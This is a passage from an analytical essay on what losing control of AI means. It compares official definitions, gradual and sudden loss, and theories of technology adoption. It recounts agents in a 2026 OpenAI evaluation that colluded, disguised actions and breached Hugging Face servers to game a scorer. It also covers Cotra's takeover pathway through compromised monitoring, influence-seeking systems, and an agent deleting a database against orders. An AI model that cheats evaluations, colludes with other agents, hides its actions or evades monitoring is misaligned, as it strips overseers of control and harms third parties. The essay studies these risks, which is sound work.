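The thieving driver controls the delivery and the company doesn't, so it makes little sense to ask whether the delivery is "under control" without saying whose control is meant. Control can also be lost at one level and kept at another. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, and the crew would then have lost control of part of the ship but not of the voyage. The iceberg opened more than four. The captain lost the ship and his life, while passengers who reached the lifeboats lost their luggage and arrived late but still got to America.

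Control isn't a fixed quantity, so some people can lose it without others gaining it. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses build into their own software, and a fault in those models could leave thousands of firms unable to work. In other cases one group does gain control at another's expense, as when a government uses AI to strengthen its hold over its citizens.

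Whether anyone controls the pace of AI development also depends on who is trying to change it. Chin and colleagues don't test their conditions on this question, but the events of 2026 allow a rough attempt:

| Who | Can set and reset the goal | Working control loop | Enough responses | Aligned smaller goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier developer | Yes, for its own models | Partly: it sees its own work, sometimes late | For its own models only | Partly |
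| A state | Yes, within its own territory | Weak: it relies on what companies report | Only if developers or their suppliers are within its reach | Partly |
| Humanity | Barely | No: it can measure but not decide | Yes in principle, few in practice | No |

A developer comes closest to meeting all four if the goal is to control its own pace. OpenAI decided to pause one kind of training after the Hugging Face attack, and did so. It was less able to see what its own agents were doing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion went unnoticed for about a week. The last column is marked "partly" because in August, researchers who had lost access to one model worked on others. A developer also can't change what its rivals do by changing its own training.

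A government with frontier developers on its territory can impose requirements on them, whereas Australia can mainly decide how people there use models that companies build elsewhere. A government that takes three months to learn of a break-in on its own server, as in the Medicare breach, probably doesn't know much about what companies are training abroad. The breach is only indirect evidence about pace, since it involved one agent and not a training programme. Departments within a government can also work against each other when one wants investment and another wants caution, like the two managers in one of Chin and colleagues' examples, one of whom keeps hiring people while the other keeps dismissing them.

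Humanity as a whole could slow AI development as much as it liked, because people build every chip and run every data centre. But almost none of this capacity is usable, because no institution can decide to use it on everyone's behalf. Many people may share the goal of slowing it. Free Press Journal lists Altman among several AI executives who have called for the industry to slow down, but their companies have continued to compete.

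These verdicts depend on an unfinished framework. Chin and colleagues leave for later work cases where several actors respond to one another's moves, and Barrett and colleagues set aside systems that have no single controller. The pace of AI development has both features.

### The objection that nobody ever had control

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Lee (2021) argues that people never had control of technology to lose. He rejects "digital creationism", the belief that technology is the product of deliberate design from above, and prefers the French philosopher Alain's comparison with Breton fishing boats. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, but bad boats sink and aren't copied, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee thinks programmers play the part of mutations in this process. The tools they inherit shape a program more than their own decisions do, and users determine which programs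 survive. He suggests that Facebook may owe more to teenagers than to its engineers.

Lee also thinks it "patently absurd" that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. Even if a smaller group tried to steer, each of its actions would change the conditions it faced next. He cites privacy law as evidence, saying it has produced small print and annoying pop-ups but little privacy.

Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose paper Chin and colleagues discuss, go further. They hold that no outsider can command a social system, because it continually reproduces itself by its own internal logic. An outsider can only disturb the system, and its own workings determine the effect. They see politics as more like a turbulent ecology than a machine. They recommend "attunement", which means learning how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb.

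Chin and colleagues reply that the two sides disagree mostly about framing. Observing a system, changing the conditions around it and nudging it are very close to what they call indirect control, as when a company steers drivers with pay and rules. Anyone who can reliably get close to a goal this way is in control, imperfectly but in a way that matters. If people give up the word "control", they can no longer distinguish a government that can steer from one that can't.

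The ozone layer is a good test of this reply, and Chin and colleagues mention it themselves. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, later tightened the cuts into a ban, and the layer is slowly recovering. All four conditions held well enough across most of the world for decades. This refutes the claim that people have never controlled anything on that scale, but it doesn't show that they could do the same with AI, because few companies made CFCs and substitutes were available.

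With privacy laws, governments set a goal and, by Lee's account, missed it, whereas in the other case they reached the goal they set. This difference is hard to describe if all anyone can ever do is disturb a system, so the contrast supports Chin and colleagues more than Lee.

However, the reply doesn't address a weakness in their definition. Whoever sets a goal also decides what is attainable, so a government could stay in control by wanting less and less. Chin and colleagues say that giving up at the first failure is a loss of control, but they also say a job-seeker who decides to retire early has successfully reset a goal, and the line between these isn't obvious. The problem is worse for humanity, whose goals they say emerge from what billions of people do. If observers infer the goal from the behaviour, they will count whatever happens as the goal, and humanity can never lose control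 of anything. The definition is useful here only if somebody stated the goal in advance, as governments did for CFCs.

Lee's position is also less bleak than his answer sounds. He ends by saying that people can still nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If so, people still have some influence to lose, whether or not "control" is the right name for it. But the comparison makes the process seem easier to steer than it is because, unlike a ship, companies and their researchers can respond to a nudge by looking for another way to their original goal. A supertanker also turns slowly, so a nudge that is strong enough when the rocks are far away may be useless when they are near.

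## Sudden and gradual loss of control

A supertanker can hit the rocks because its engine has just failed or because its captain began to turn an hour too late. Writers on AI use "loss of control" for both kinds of failure, and sometimes for minor mishaps. Chin and colleagues' four conditions help establish whether someone is in control at a given moment, but they don't specify how badly or for how long the conditions must fail before a society has lost control of AI.

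### How much has to go wrong

The best-known definition of loss of control comes from the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence that a group of governments commissioned from scientists led by Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition defines it as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Under this definition, people haven't lost control of a system they can easily switch off, however badly it has behaved.

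*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergency planning, uses the same definition. It uses the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to separate emergencies that a response could still end from those it could not. Even emergencies that no response could end need not involve extinction, since people might live on indefinitely with little or no influence.

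The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very expensive. The new wording includes those cases.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a much lower bar. It covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that a model that cheats on a test arguably already meets this description. They also cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it not to change anything. Neither case meets the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people could easily regain control.

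A low bar makes sense in a code that tells developers which risks to assess, since small failures can warn of larger ones. But if one term covers both a cheating model and the end of human self-government, people need some way to tell the two apart, and Stix and colleagues tried to supply one. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these 12 by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the range into degrees:

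| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction |

The $1.4 billion line is a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The top of the scale is $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times higher, so the middle degree ranges from a bad cyberattack to a catastrophe that nearly ends the world.

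More seriously, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. They argue that long disasters cost more than short ones, and they admit that the measure is imperfect, but it cannot distinguish a brief, terrible event from a mild one that never ends. If AI systems came to run an economy, output doubled, and people permanently lost any say in what it produced, there would be no economic damage, so the case would not count as a loss of control.

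### Whether the machines have to resist

The definitions also differ over what AI systems must do for control to be lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out a distinction taken from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, either because they trust the systems or because their competitors do the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise.

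*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both forms of loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report focuses on the active form and covers over-reliance on AI partly under a separate heading, human autonomy.

Empirical studies tend to leave out passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which grades the quality of the evidence rather than estimating probability. Their review excluded passive loss and covered models only up to mid-2025. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. Both omissions are reasonable, since researchers can observe a model disabling its monitor much more easily than a ministry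 losing the ability to make decisions. But as a result, the evidence mostly concerns sudden, hostile loss of control and gives little indication of how likely gradual loss is.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the passive form, drawn from interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI. It concludes that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and "gradually transfer decision-making authority they never intended to give". Interviews can't show how common this is, but monitoring only the agents would miss it.

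### Slow damage that ends in collapse

Gradual loss of control can fall outside the definition of a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), counts only "a single decisive event" as a catastrophe, which excludes a series of events that do terrible damage only when added together. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, usually caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that people gave it carelessly.

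Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions, which researchers usually classify as social or ethical risks, include manipulation, insecure software, mass surveillance and lost jobs. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, several of them grow together and make each other worse. For instance, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise after a cyberattack, and a badly handled cyberattack further reduces their trust in institutions.

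The difference matters most for prevention. If one superintelligent system would cause the catastrophe, stopping that system prevents it. In the accumulative case, the final shock may be something a healthier society would have survived, so preventing it only delays the collapse until the next shock. Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a sudden collapse, though. The trigger may be modest, but historians could identify the day the collapse began.

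In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *What Failure Looks Like*, a two-part story that needs no decisive event for most of its length. The first part starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error against something measurable. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. At first this does little harm, because people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. But systems learn to exploit the new measure too, and each round makes it harder to see the gap between what people measure and what they want. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with systems that are very good at producing satisfied ratings. Companies report profits and citizens report that they are content, while people have less and less influence over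 where society is heading.

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well in tests helps a system gain it. These systems behave well as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack puts many automated systems into unfamiliar conditions at once. Some fail, their failures create unfamiliar conditions for others, and people discover that they can neither manage without the systems nor regain control of them.

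Each part depends on an assumption that could be false. The slow decline requires AI systems to learn to exploit bad measures faster than people correct them, and better AI might help people spot bad measures. The sudden breakdown requires influence-seeking to arise in training and survive attempts to find it. When Christiano wrote, the argument for this second assumption was almost entirely theoretical. The Hugging Face attack, the largest real case so far of AI systems escaping their developer's control, began with systems trying to earn a good score.

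### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show their full abilities. On 8 July it started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead found a way to communicate, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and divided up the work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

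The agents were trying to cheat on their exercises. Many had exercises that were impossible because the exercises' creators had made mistakes. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but their reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the other agents. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used such a check.

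Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Hugging Face noticed first, when its own defensive AI systems raised the alarm, and it rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials (IO+, 2026, *AI agents on the loose*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company made the attack public on 16 July and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. Some observers consider the incident the first real case of loss of control (Booth, 2026).

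By then the attack had been over for about six days. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not determine why they ended. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped it on purpose. Altman later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the "rogue model", according to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

The attack took three days, but in its technical report OpenAI traced unexpected communication between agents back to May and attributed an early July outage to the agents. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that agents had escaped OpenAI's control several other times. Anyone who saw the agents' messages in May would have had about two months' warning of a sudden event.

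### How bad the attack was

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They had so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and these agents often made mistakes. The investigators are cautious about what they may have missed. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions. All the cases they saw were small, but such disguise undermines the records people need to know what a system has done.

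Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or found an answer file, and wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks that another equally large jump in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then compromise the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the operation, until the company's work ran through them. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

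The percentage is hard to interpret. It describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved towards what a takeover would need, but they are still very far from having the necessary power. The July agents never achieved even the first step, though Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to hide. In late August she expected frontier agents to be capable of that step within about six months, or by around the end of February 2027. Her forecast will be hard to check, because nobody would report an operation that stayed hidden.

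Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, and that the system was doing a task its developer had given it. She is probably right about the cause, since both OpenAI and METR trace the attack to agents pursuing a score. But none of the main definitions of loss of control depends on why a system misbehaves, so a developer that can't reliably get a system to do what it wants because of a faulty reward still lacks control.

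The answer depends on which definition is used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) offers another, in which loss of control means that models depart so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can't prevent or constrain the results.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | No one in control, and regaining control extremely costly or impossible | No |
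| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | AI outside human control, with no clear path back | No |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct it |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can't reliably predict or steer a system | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | An operator can't prevent or constrain the results | Arguably, for a few days |
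| Stix and colleagues | Depends on damage and persistence | Probably a deviation |
| Kasirzadeh | Collapse without recovery | No, though it could be one of many accumulating disruptions |

Most of the disagreement is about recovery. For several days, nobody who knew what the agents were doing could direct them, and Hugging Face could protect only its own machines. This meets half of the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It doesn't meet the other half, that control is hard to regain. Regaining control was easy partly because the agents were trying to pass a test and did nothing effective to keep going after their runs ended. Agents with a longer-term aim could have been much harder to bring back under control.

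### A point of no return that nobody notices

If recovery is the test, people can lose control without any event that marks the loss. A heap of sand is still a heap after one grain is removed, but if someone keeps removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Heaps exist even though nobody can name the grain whose removal ends one. Philosophers call a boundary like this vague. The boundary between having and lacking control of a society's institutions is probably vague too, so the absence of a date is no evidence that control has not been lost.

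Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and AI safety researcher, made the idea more precise in a 2020 post, *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*. He argued that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down, so it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

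This could happen quietly. In a hypothetical country, 100 specialists can do an essential job, such as checking the safety of dams, without AI. AI systems start doing most of the work, so the country stops hiring. Each year 15% of the remaining specialists retire or change jobs, and training a new generation takes at least 25 of them. After n years, 100 × 0.85^n remain, so after nine years there are too few to train replacements.

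| End of year | Specialists left | Departures that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 15 |
| 4 | 52 | 9 |
| 8 | 27 | 5 |
| 9 | 23 | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 2 |

The country passes its point of no return in an otherwise ordinary ninth year. The dams are safe, the AI systems work, and four people leave, fewer than in any earlier year. If the systems fail in the fourteenth year and nobody can take over, newspapers will date the disaster to that failure, although the country lost the means to recover about five years earlier.

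The longer it takes to train new specialists, the earlier the country has to start, and if training is slow, even the ninth year is too late. If training takes five years, specialists keep leaving at the same rate, and 25 must remain at the end, the country has to start with at least 25 ÷ 0.85^5, or about 56. It falls below that number in the fourth year.

The threshold is less exact than the arithmetic. Perhaps 22 good teachers could manage, or some of the retired specialists would come back for enough money. The country might also hire teachers from abroad, which would make its loss extremely expensive to reverse, but not impossible. If every other country has also let its specialists go, however, there is nobody to hire, and the loss may be permanent for all of them.

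Stix and colleagues describe a milder condition, a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. They think society will probably reach this state and will then have to prevent a trigger indefinitely. Years four to eight in the example are similar, because the country depends on its AI systems but could still escape with enough effort, which it could not do after a true point of no return.

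Kokotajlo's idea is useful for planning but much less useful for judging whether the point has already passed. Normal-looking life doesn't refute a claim that it has, because life is expected to look normal after that point. The claim also gives people a reason to stop trying, which would be a serious mistake if the claim were false. The idea can be tested in the dam example by counting the specialists. Testing a claim about a whole society would require an equivalent number and a reason to think that recovery fails below it.

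### Whether force still has to change hands

In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on risks from advanced AI, raised what is probably the most important objection to gradual stories. He thought Christiano's phrasing misled readers into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. Shulman argued that if AI systems end up running the world against people's wishes, they must at some stage control military force that people can't overcome, even if the story leaves that stage out.

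The argument works because force can reverse most other losses. Governments have seized companies, closed banks and broadcasters, and cancelled debts. People who had lost their jobs and their influence over culture to AI could still take these back, as long as soldiers and police obeyed them and could win. On this view, a gradual decline is recoverable until the balance of force shifts, and that shift is the decisive event, even if it gets little attention in accounts of gradual decline. Cotra's path to takeover fits the objection well, since it begins with a hidden operation but ends with agents seizing hard power.

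Christiano accepted this for the second part of his story, in which influence-seeking systems take control, but disagreed about the first. He replied that people can probably train systems not to kill anyone, and that such systems might go on producing scenes that look fine to human judges long after things had gone badly wrong. The facts that would reveal the problem would be too complicated for people to understand, so they would still have an army but no reason they could recognise for using it. Anyone who defines control by a working control loop can accept this answer, because force is a means of intervening and is useless to people who can't see what is happening.

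Defenders of the gradual view can also accept that control of military force passes from humans to machines, but deny that this requires a decisive event. Armies might automate their supply lines first, then their drones, then the planning that decides where the drones go. At some point the automated part would become strong enough to defeat the rest. That threshold would be real, but like the ninth year in the dam example, it could pass on an ordinary day. There might be no fighting, and nobody would know unless someone tried to take back control and failed.

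Roman history suggests a third reply. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched on Rome with his own legions and took the city, an apparent decisive moment in the state's loss of control over its armies. On the usual account, he could do this because soldiers had come to depend on their generals rather than the state for land and rewards. The march was already illegal, and the law did not stop it. The Republic then lasted, at least in name, for about another sixty years, and historians still disagree about when it ended. So even when there is a decisive moment, the chance to prevent the loss of control may have come earlier.

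The weakest reply to Shulman's objection is that a government could come to depend on AI systems too much to shut them down. If they run a country's hospitals, power grid and food supply, shutting them down might mean letting many citizens die, and the government would probably never give the order. But governments have accepted enormous losses in wars they thought they had to fight. Extreme harm from a shutdown would be enough for loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, but it would not make the loss permanent, and Shulman's objection is about permanence.

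These replies leave a disagreement about what happens to people's control of armed force once economies and states can run without them, which is central to the gradual disempowerment thesis. Until that is settled, the objection counts much more against some accounts of gradual loss than others. It defeats an account in which people still command their armies, can tell what has gone wrong, and would survive correcting it. If any of these conditions fails before armed force changes hands, people have already lost control by then.

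## Why societies adopt technology they might refuse

Accounts of a gradual loss of control depend on people adopting technology that many of them might prefer to refuse. An army that automates one job after another, for example, probably does so because it expects rival armies to do the same. One old explanation for such adoption is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it.

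Few scholars call themselves technological determinists. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the department where he began his doctorate treated determinism as a position nobody serious held. But several serious writers had held similar views, and each tried to explain how people could build every machine themselves and still not control the result.

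### Technology that seems to move by itself

In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method rationally devised for efficiency, including accounting and military drill as well as machinery. He argued that once one method is shown to get better measurable results than the others, people no longer have a real choice. A manager or surgeon still decides, but only by picking the method with the best results. Ellul also argued that techniques multiply without anyone planning it, because each creates problems that only another technique can solve. Cars produce traffic, for example, and traffic needs signals, licences and insurance.

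Ellul's first step is incomplete because a method is efficient only relative to some goal. The fastest road through a town is seldom the quietest, for example, so the argument also needs an explanation of why people so often end up measuring speed rather than quiet.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that a big technical system works only if its surroundings suit it. A power network needs steady fuel, trained staff and predictable customers, so the organisations that run it press for laws and habits that secure them. Eventually they adjust their goals to the equipment they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. A utility with spare capacity, for example, persuades households to use more electricity. Winner proposed disconnecting systems from time to time to find out how much people have come to depend on them.

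The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technical system is easy to redirect when it is young but becomes harder to redirect as it accumulates money, factories, trained people and laws. He called this technological momentum. His example was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia under high pressure. After the war its engineers and plants needed work, so it applied the same methods to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell during the Depression. In 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, accepted a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed the petrol's price. Hughes thought the earlier investment had helped to draw the firm into that alliance, although its managers' decisions had looked sensible at each stage.

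Technological momentum is a reason to steer technologies early. Dafoe agrees that early investments deserve scrutiny, but he suspects that scholars exaggerate how often a different start would have led to a different outcome. For instance, the basic ideas behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so somebody would probably have made the breakthroughs even if the pioneers had not.

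### Markets and bureaucracies as the first inhuman systems

Cosma Shalizi took the argument further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post that he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". (In physics, an event's past light cone is everything that could have influenced it.) Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found in that period each feature that futurists expect, including unpredictable technical growth, the collapse of old limits of distance, and the fusion of people with machines.

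Shalizi offered the market and the modern bureaucracy as the inhuman minds, calling them "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". They are made up of people but treat them as disposable, and they keep drawing in more of the world. He called this expansion a "drive" because "purpose" would suggest that the systems think.

The economic historian Brad DeLong endorsed the idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), placing the break between 1776 and 1914. Before about 1800, he argued, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. Since then, economic change has been one of the main parts of history.

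If they are right, a singularity can be slow. British output per person grew by less than 1% a year in the first decades of industrialisation, which would be considered poor today, and DeLong estimated that in 2013 only a tenth of humanity lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000. Yet the old way of life ended without anyone directing the change, which is what von Neumann had feared. People can also live through such a change, and many can end up much better off. AI developers would be working within systems that had escaped human direction before computers existed, so a search for the moment when AI slips out of control might start a century or two too late.

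The comparison fits Good's idea less well, because markets do not design cleverer markets. Shalizi also overstates how far the systems escaped control. Between the 1830s and the 1940s, governments limited working hours, took charge of currencies and insured people against unemployment. They set these goals and largely reached them, so by Chin and colleagues' definition they regained some control. But they rarely managed to leave the system altogether, and Shalizi's term "drive" describes that difficulty without explaining it.

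### The people in the room

From the 1980s, historians and sociologists known as social constructivists attacked the idea of technology as an autonomous force. Dafoe summarises their complaint as "You don't see the machine in the room". When they studied how particular technologies developed, they found only people with interests and ideas who disagreed about what they were building.

The standard example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in 1984. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and rather dangerous. Many other people, including women who had to ride in long skirts, thought the danger was a defect. Neither group was wrong, because they wanted the machine for different things. The winning design, with two equal wheels, came out of years of argument between such groups, and nobody could have deduced it from the physics at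 the start.

Constructivists also had a moral reason for insisting on this. If technology develops by itself, nobody has to answer for it.

However, one detail in their bicycle history supports the other side. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it. They stopped laughing when riders who used it began to win races. Racing cyclists could still choose solid tyres, but those who wanted to win had to switch.

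### How competition selects

Dafoe's own theory, published in 2015, starts from the observation that researchers who study individual decisions tend to conclude that people choose their technology, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that technology follows a course. He thinks both groups are describing something real at their own scale. In his analogy, one group of scientists explains waves by wind and another by thrown stones, and both laugh at a colleague who has noticed that the water rises when the moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the pattern but can't explain how the moon could cause it.

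Dafoe explains the long-run patterns by military and economic competition. When a new technology appears, each society may at first use it, ignore it or ban it. Then one society finds a use that makes it richer or better armed. Every way of life needs resources to survive, and most tend to spread, so sooner or later the stronger society presses on its neighbours through trade or force. The neighbours must then adopt the technology or lose resources to the stronger society. Either way the technology spreads, even if nearly everyone preferred the world before it.

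Competition therefore supplies what Ellul's account lacked. A society may value quiet roads, but competition with rivals tests only whether it can supply an army. Critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Most of the time nobody has to fight, because people foresee the pressure and act early. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, in which engineers test a model wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of real planes. A government does something similar when it modernises its army after watching a neighbour's defeat.

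Dafoe also places the pressures in layers. Individual taste and culture govern small choices, economic and military competition limit which cultures can last, and the natural environment limits which competitors can. Competition and the environment still leave plenty of room for choice. Competition may require a country to have electricity without dictating who owns the power stations. By Hughes's account, small local suppliers suited Britain's democratic habits and survived until their costs became too high. Dafoe dates the change to a national grid to the Second World War, but Parliament legislated for it in 1926, after the First World War had shown how badly the scattered system served munitions factories. The earlier date fits his theory equally well.

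The foresight step makes the theory hard to test. If people act on threats that never materialise, a critic can say that they were really following an ideology of growth or national greatness, and Dafoe concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate. The theory also risks circularity, because any practice that survives can look, afterwards, like one that competition required. A good test needs a society that was sheltered from competition and then suddenly exposed to it.

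### What Japan gave up

Dafoe's test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868. Japanese armies adopted guns quickly after Portuguese traders brought them in the 1540s. In Dafoe's telling, the shoguns then "sort of uninvented" them by gathering the gunmakers in one place and paying them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. Japan went without guns for about two centuries because its rulers chose a samurai way of life over an efficient weapon.

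The story became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin wanted to show that a society could turn back from a dangerous weapon, and readers worried about nuclear arms were receptive. Early doubts concerned the lessons he drew rather than his facts. In the review *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979), a historian of modern Europe, could not see how the episode proved that a country can prosper without economic growth, but thought Perrin had told the story well.

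Specialists in Japanese history reject Perrin's story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings, which rest on records that Perrin had not used. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households of the Shiiba mountain villages had 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they had 586. After a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the following year. According to Enomoto, the American historian David Howell has also refuted Perrin. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) treats guns as an ordinary part of that society.

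The authorities mostly limited who could wear a sword in public, which marked a person's class, and what people could do with their guns. A law of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns or other weapons in a fight over land or water. Villages vetted their own gun users, and one man lost permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. Lords and protesting villagers mostly kept an unwritten understanding not to shoot at each other. Enomoto concludes that the country restrained violence without giving up the weapons, which is arguably more impressive than what Perrin described.

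Perrin's version has some basis. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, required makers to get approval for sales, and paid some of them a salary whether or not they produced anything. Output at Sakai, one of the main centres, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by 1700. By one estimate, though, 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in the country, and people still knew how to make them.

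So Japan's real refusal was of most foreign contact. From the 1630s the shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad and confined European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. They had beaten every rival lord at home, and with no wars to fight, neither they nor the lords had much reason to improve their weapons. Japanese soldiers still carried sixteenth-century-style matchlocks when Europeans had moved on to rifles.

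This correction has mixed implications for Dafoe's argument. Japan is no longer an example of a people giving up a weapon that their rivals were using, since for two centuries they had no active rivals. But military innovation stopped where competition did, as his mechanism predicts. The refusal was also the rulers' decision. They feared well-armed lords and foreign influence, and few of their subjects had any say.

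### Perry's ships and the Meiji turn

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay near the shogun's capital, with orders to open Japan to trade. He said he would return for an answer the next year. According to Dafoe, when Japanese officials asked whether he would bring his ships again, he replied that he would bring more. He returned with a larger fleet, and in March 1854 the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports.

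Foreign pressure had begun to change Japanese policy before he arrived. Britain had defeated China in 1842, and the news led the shogunate to withdraw its standing order to fire on foreign ships. By 1850 the Saga domain, near Nagasaki, had built a furnace for casting iron cannon with the help of a Dutch book. Saga's lord had learned from another country's defeat, much as Dafoe's engineers learn from a wind tunnel.

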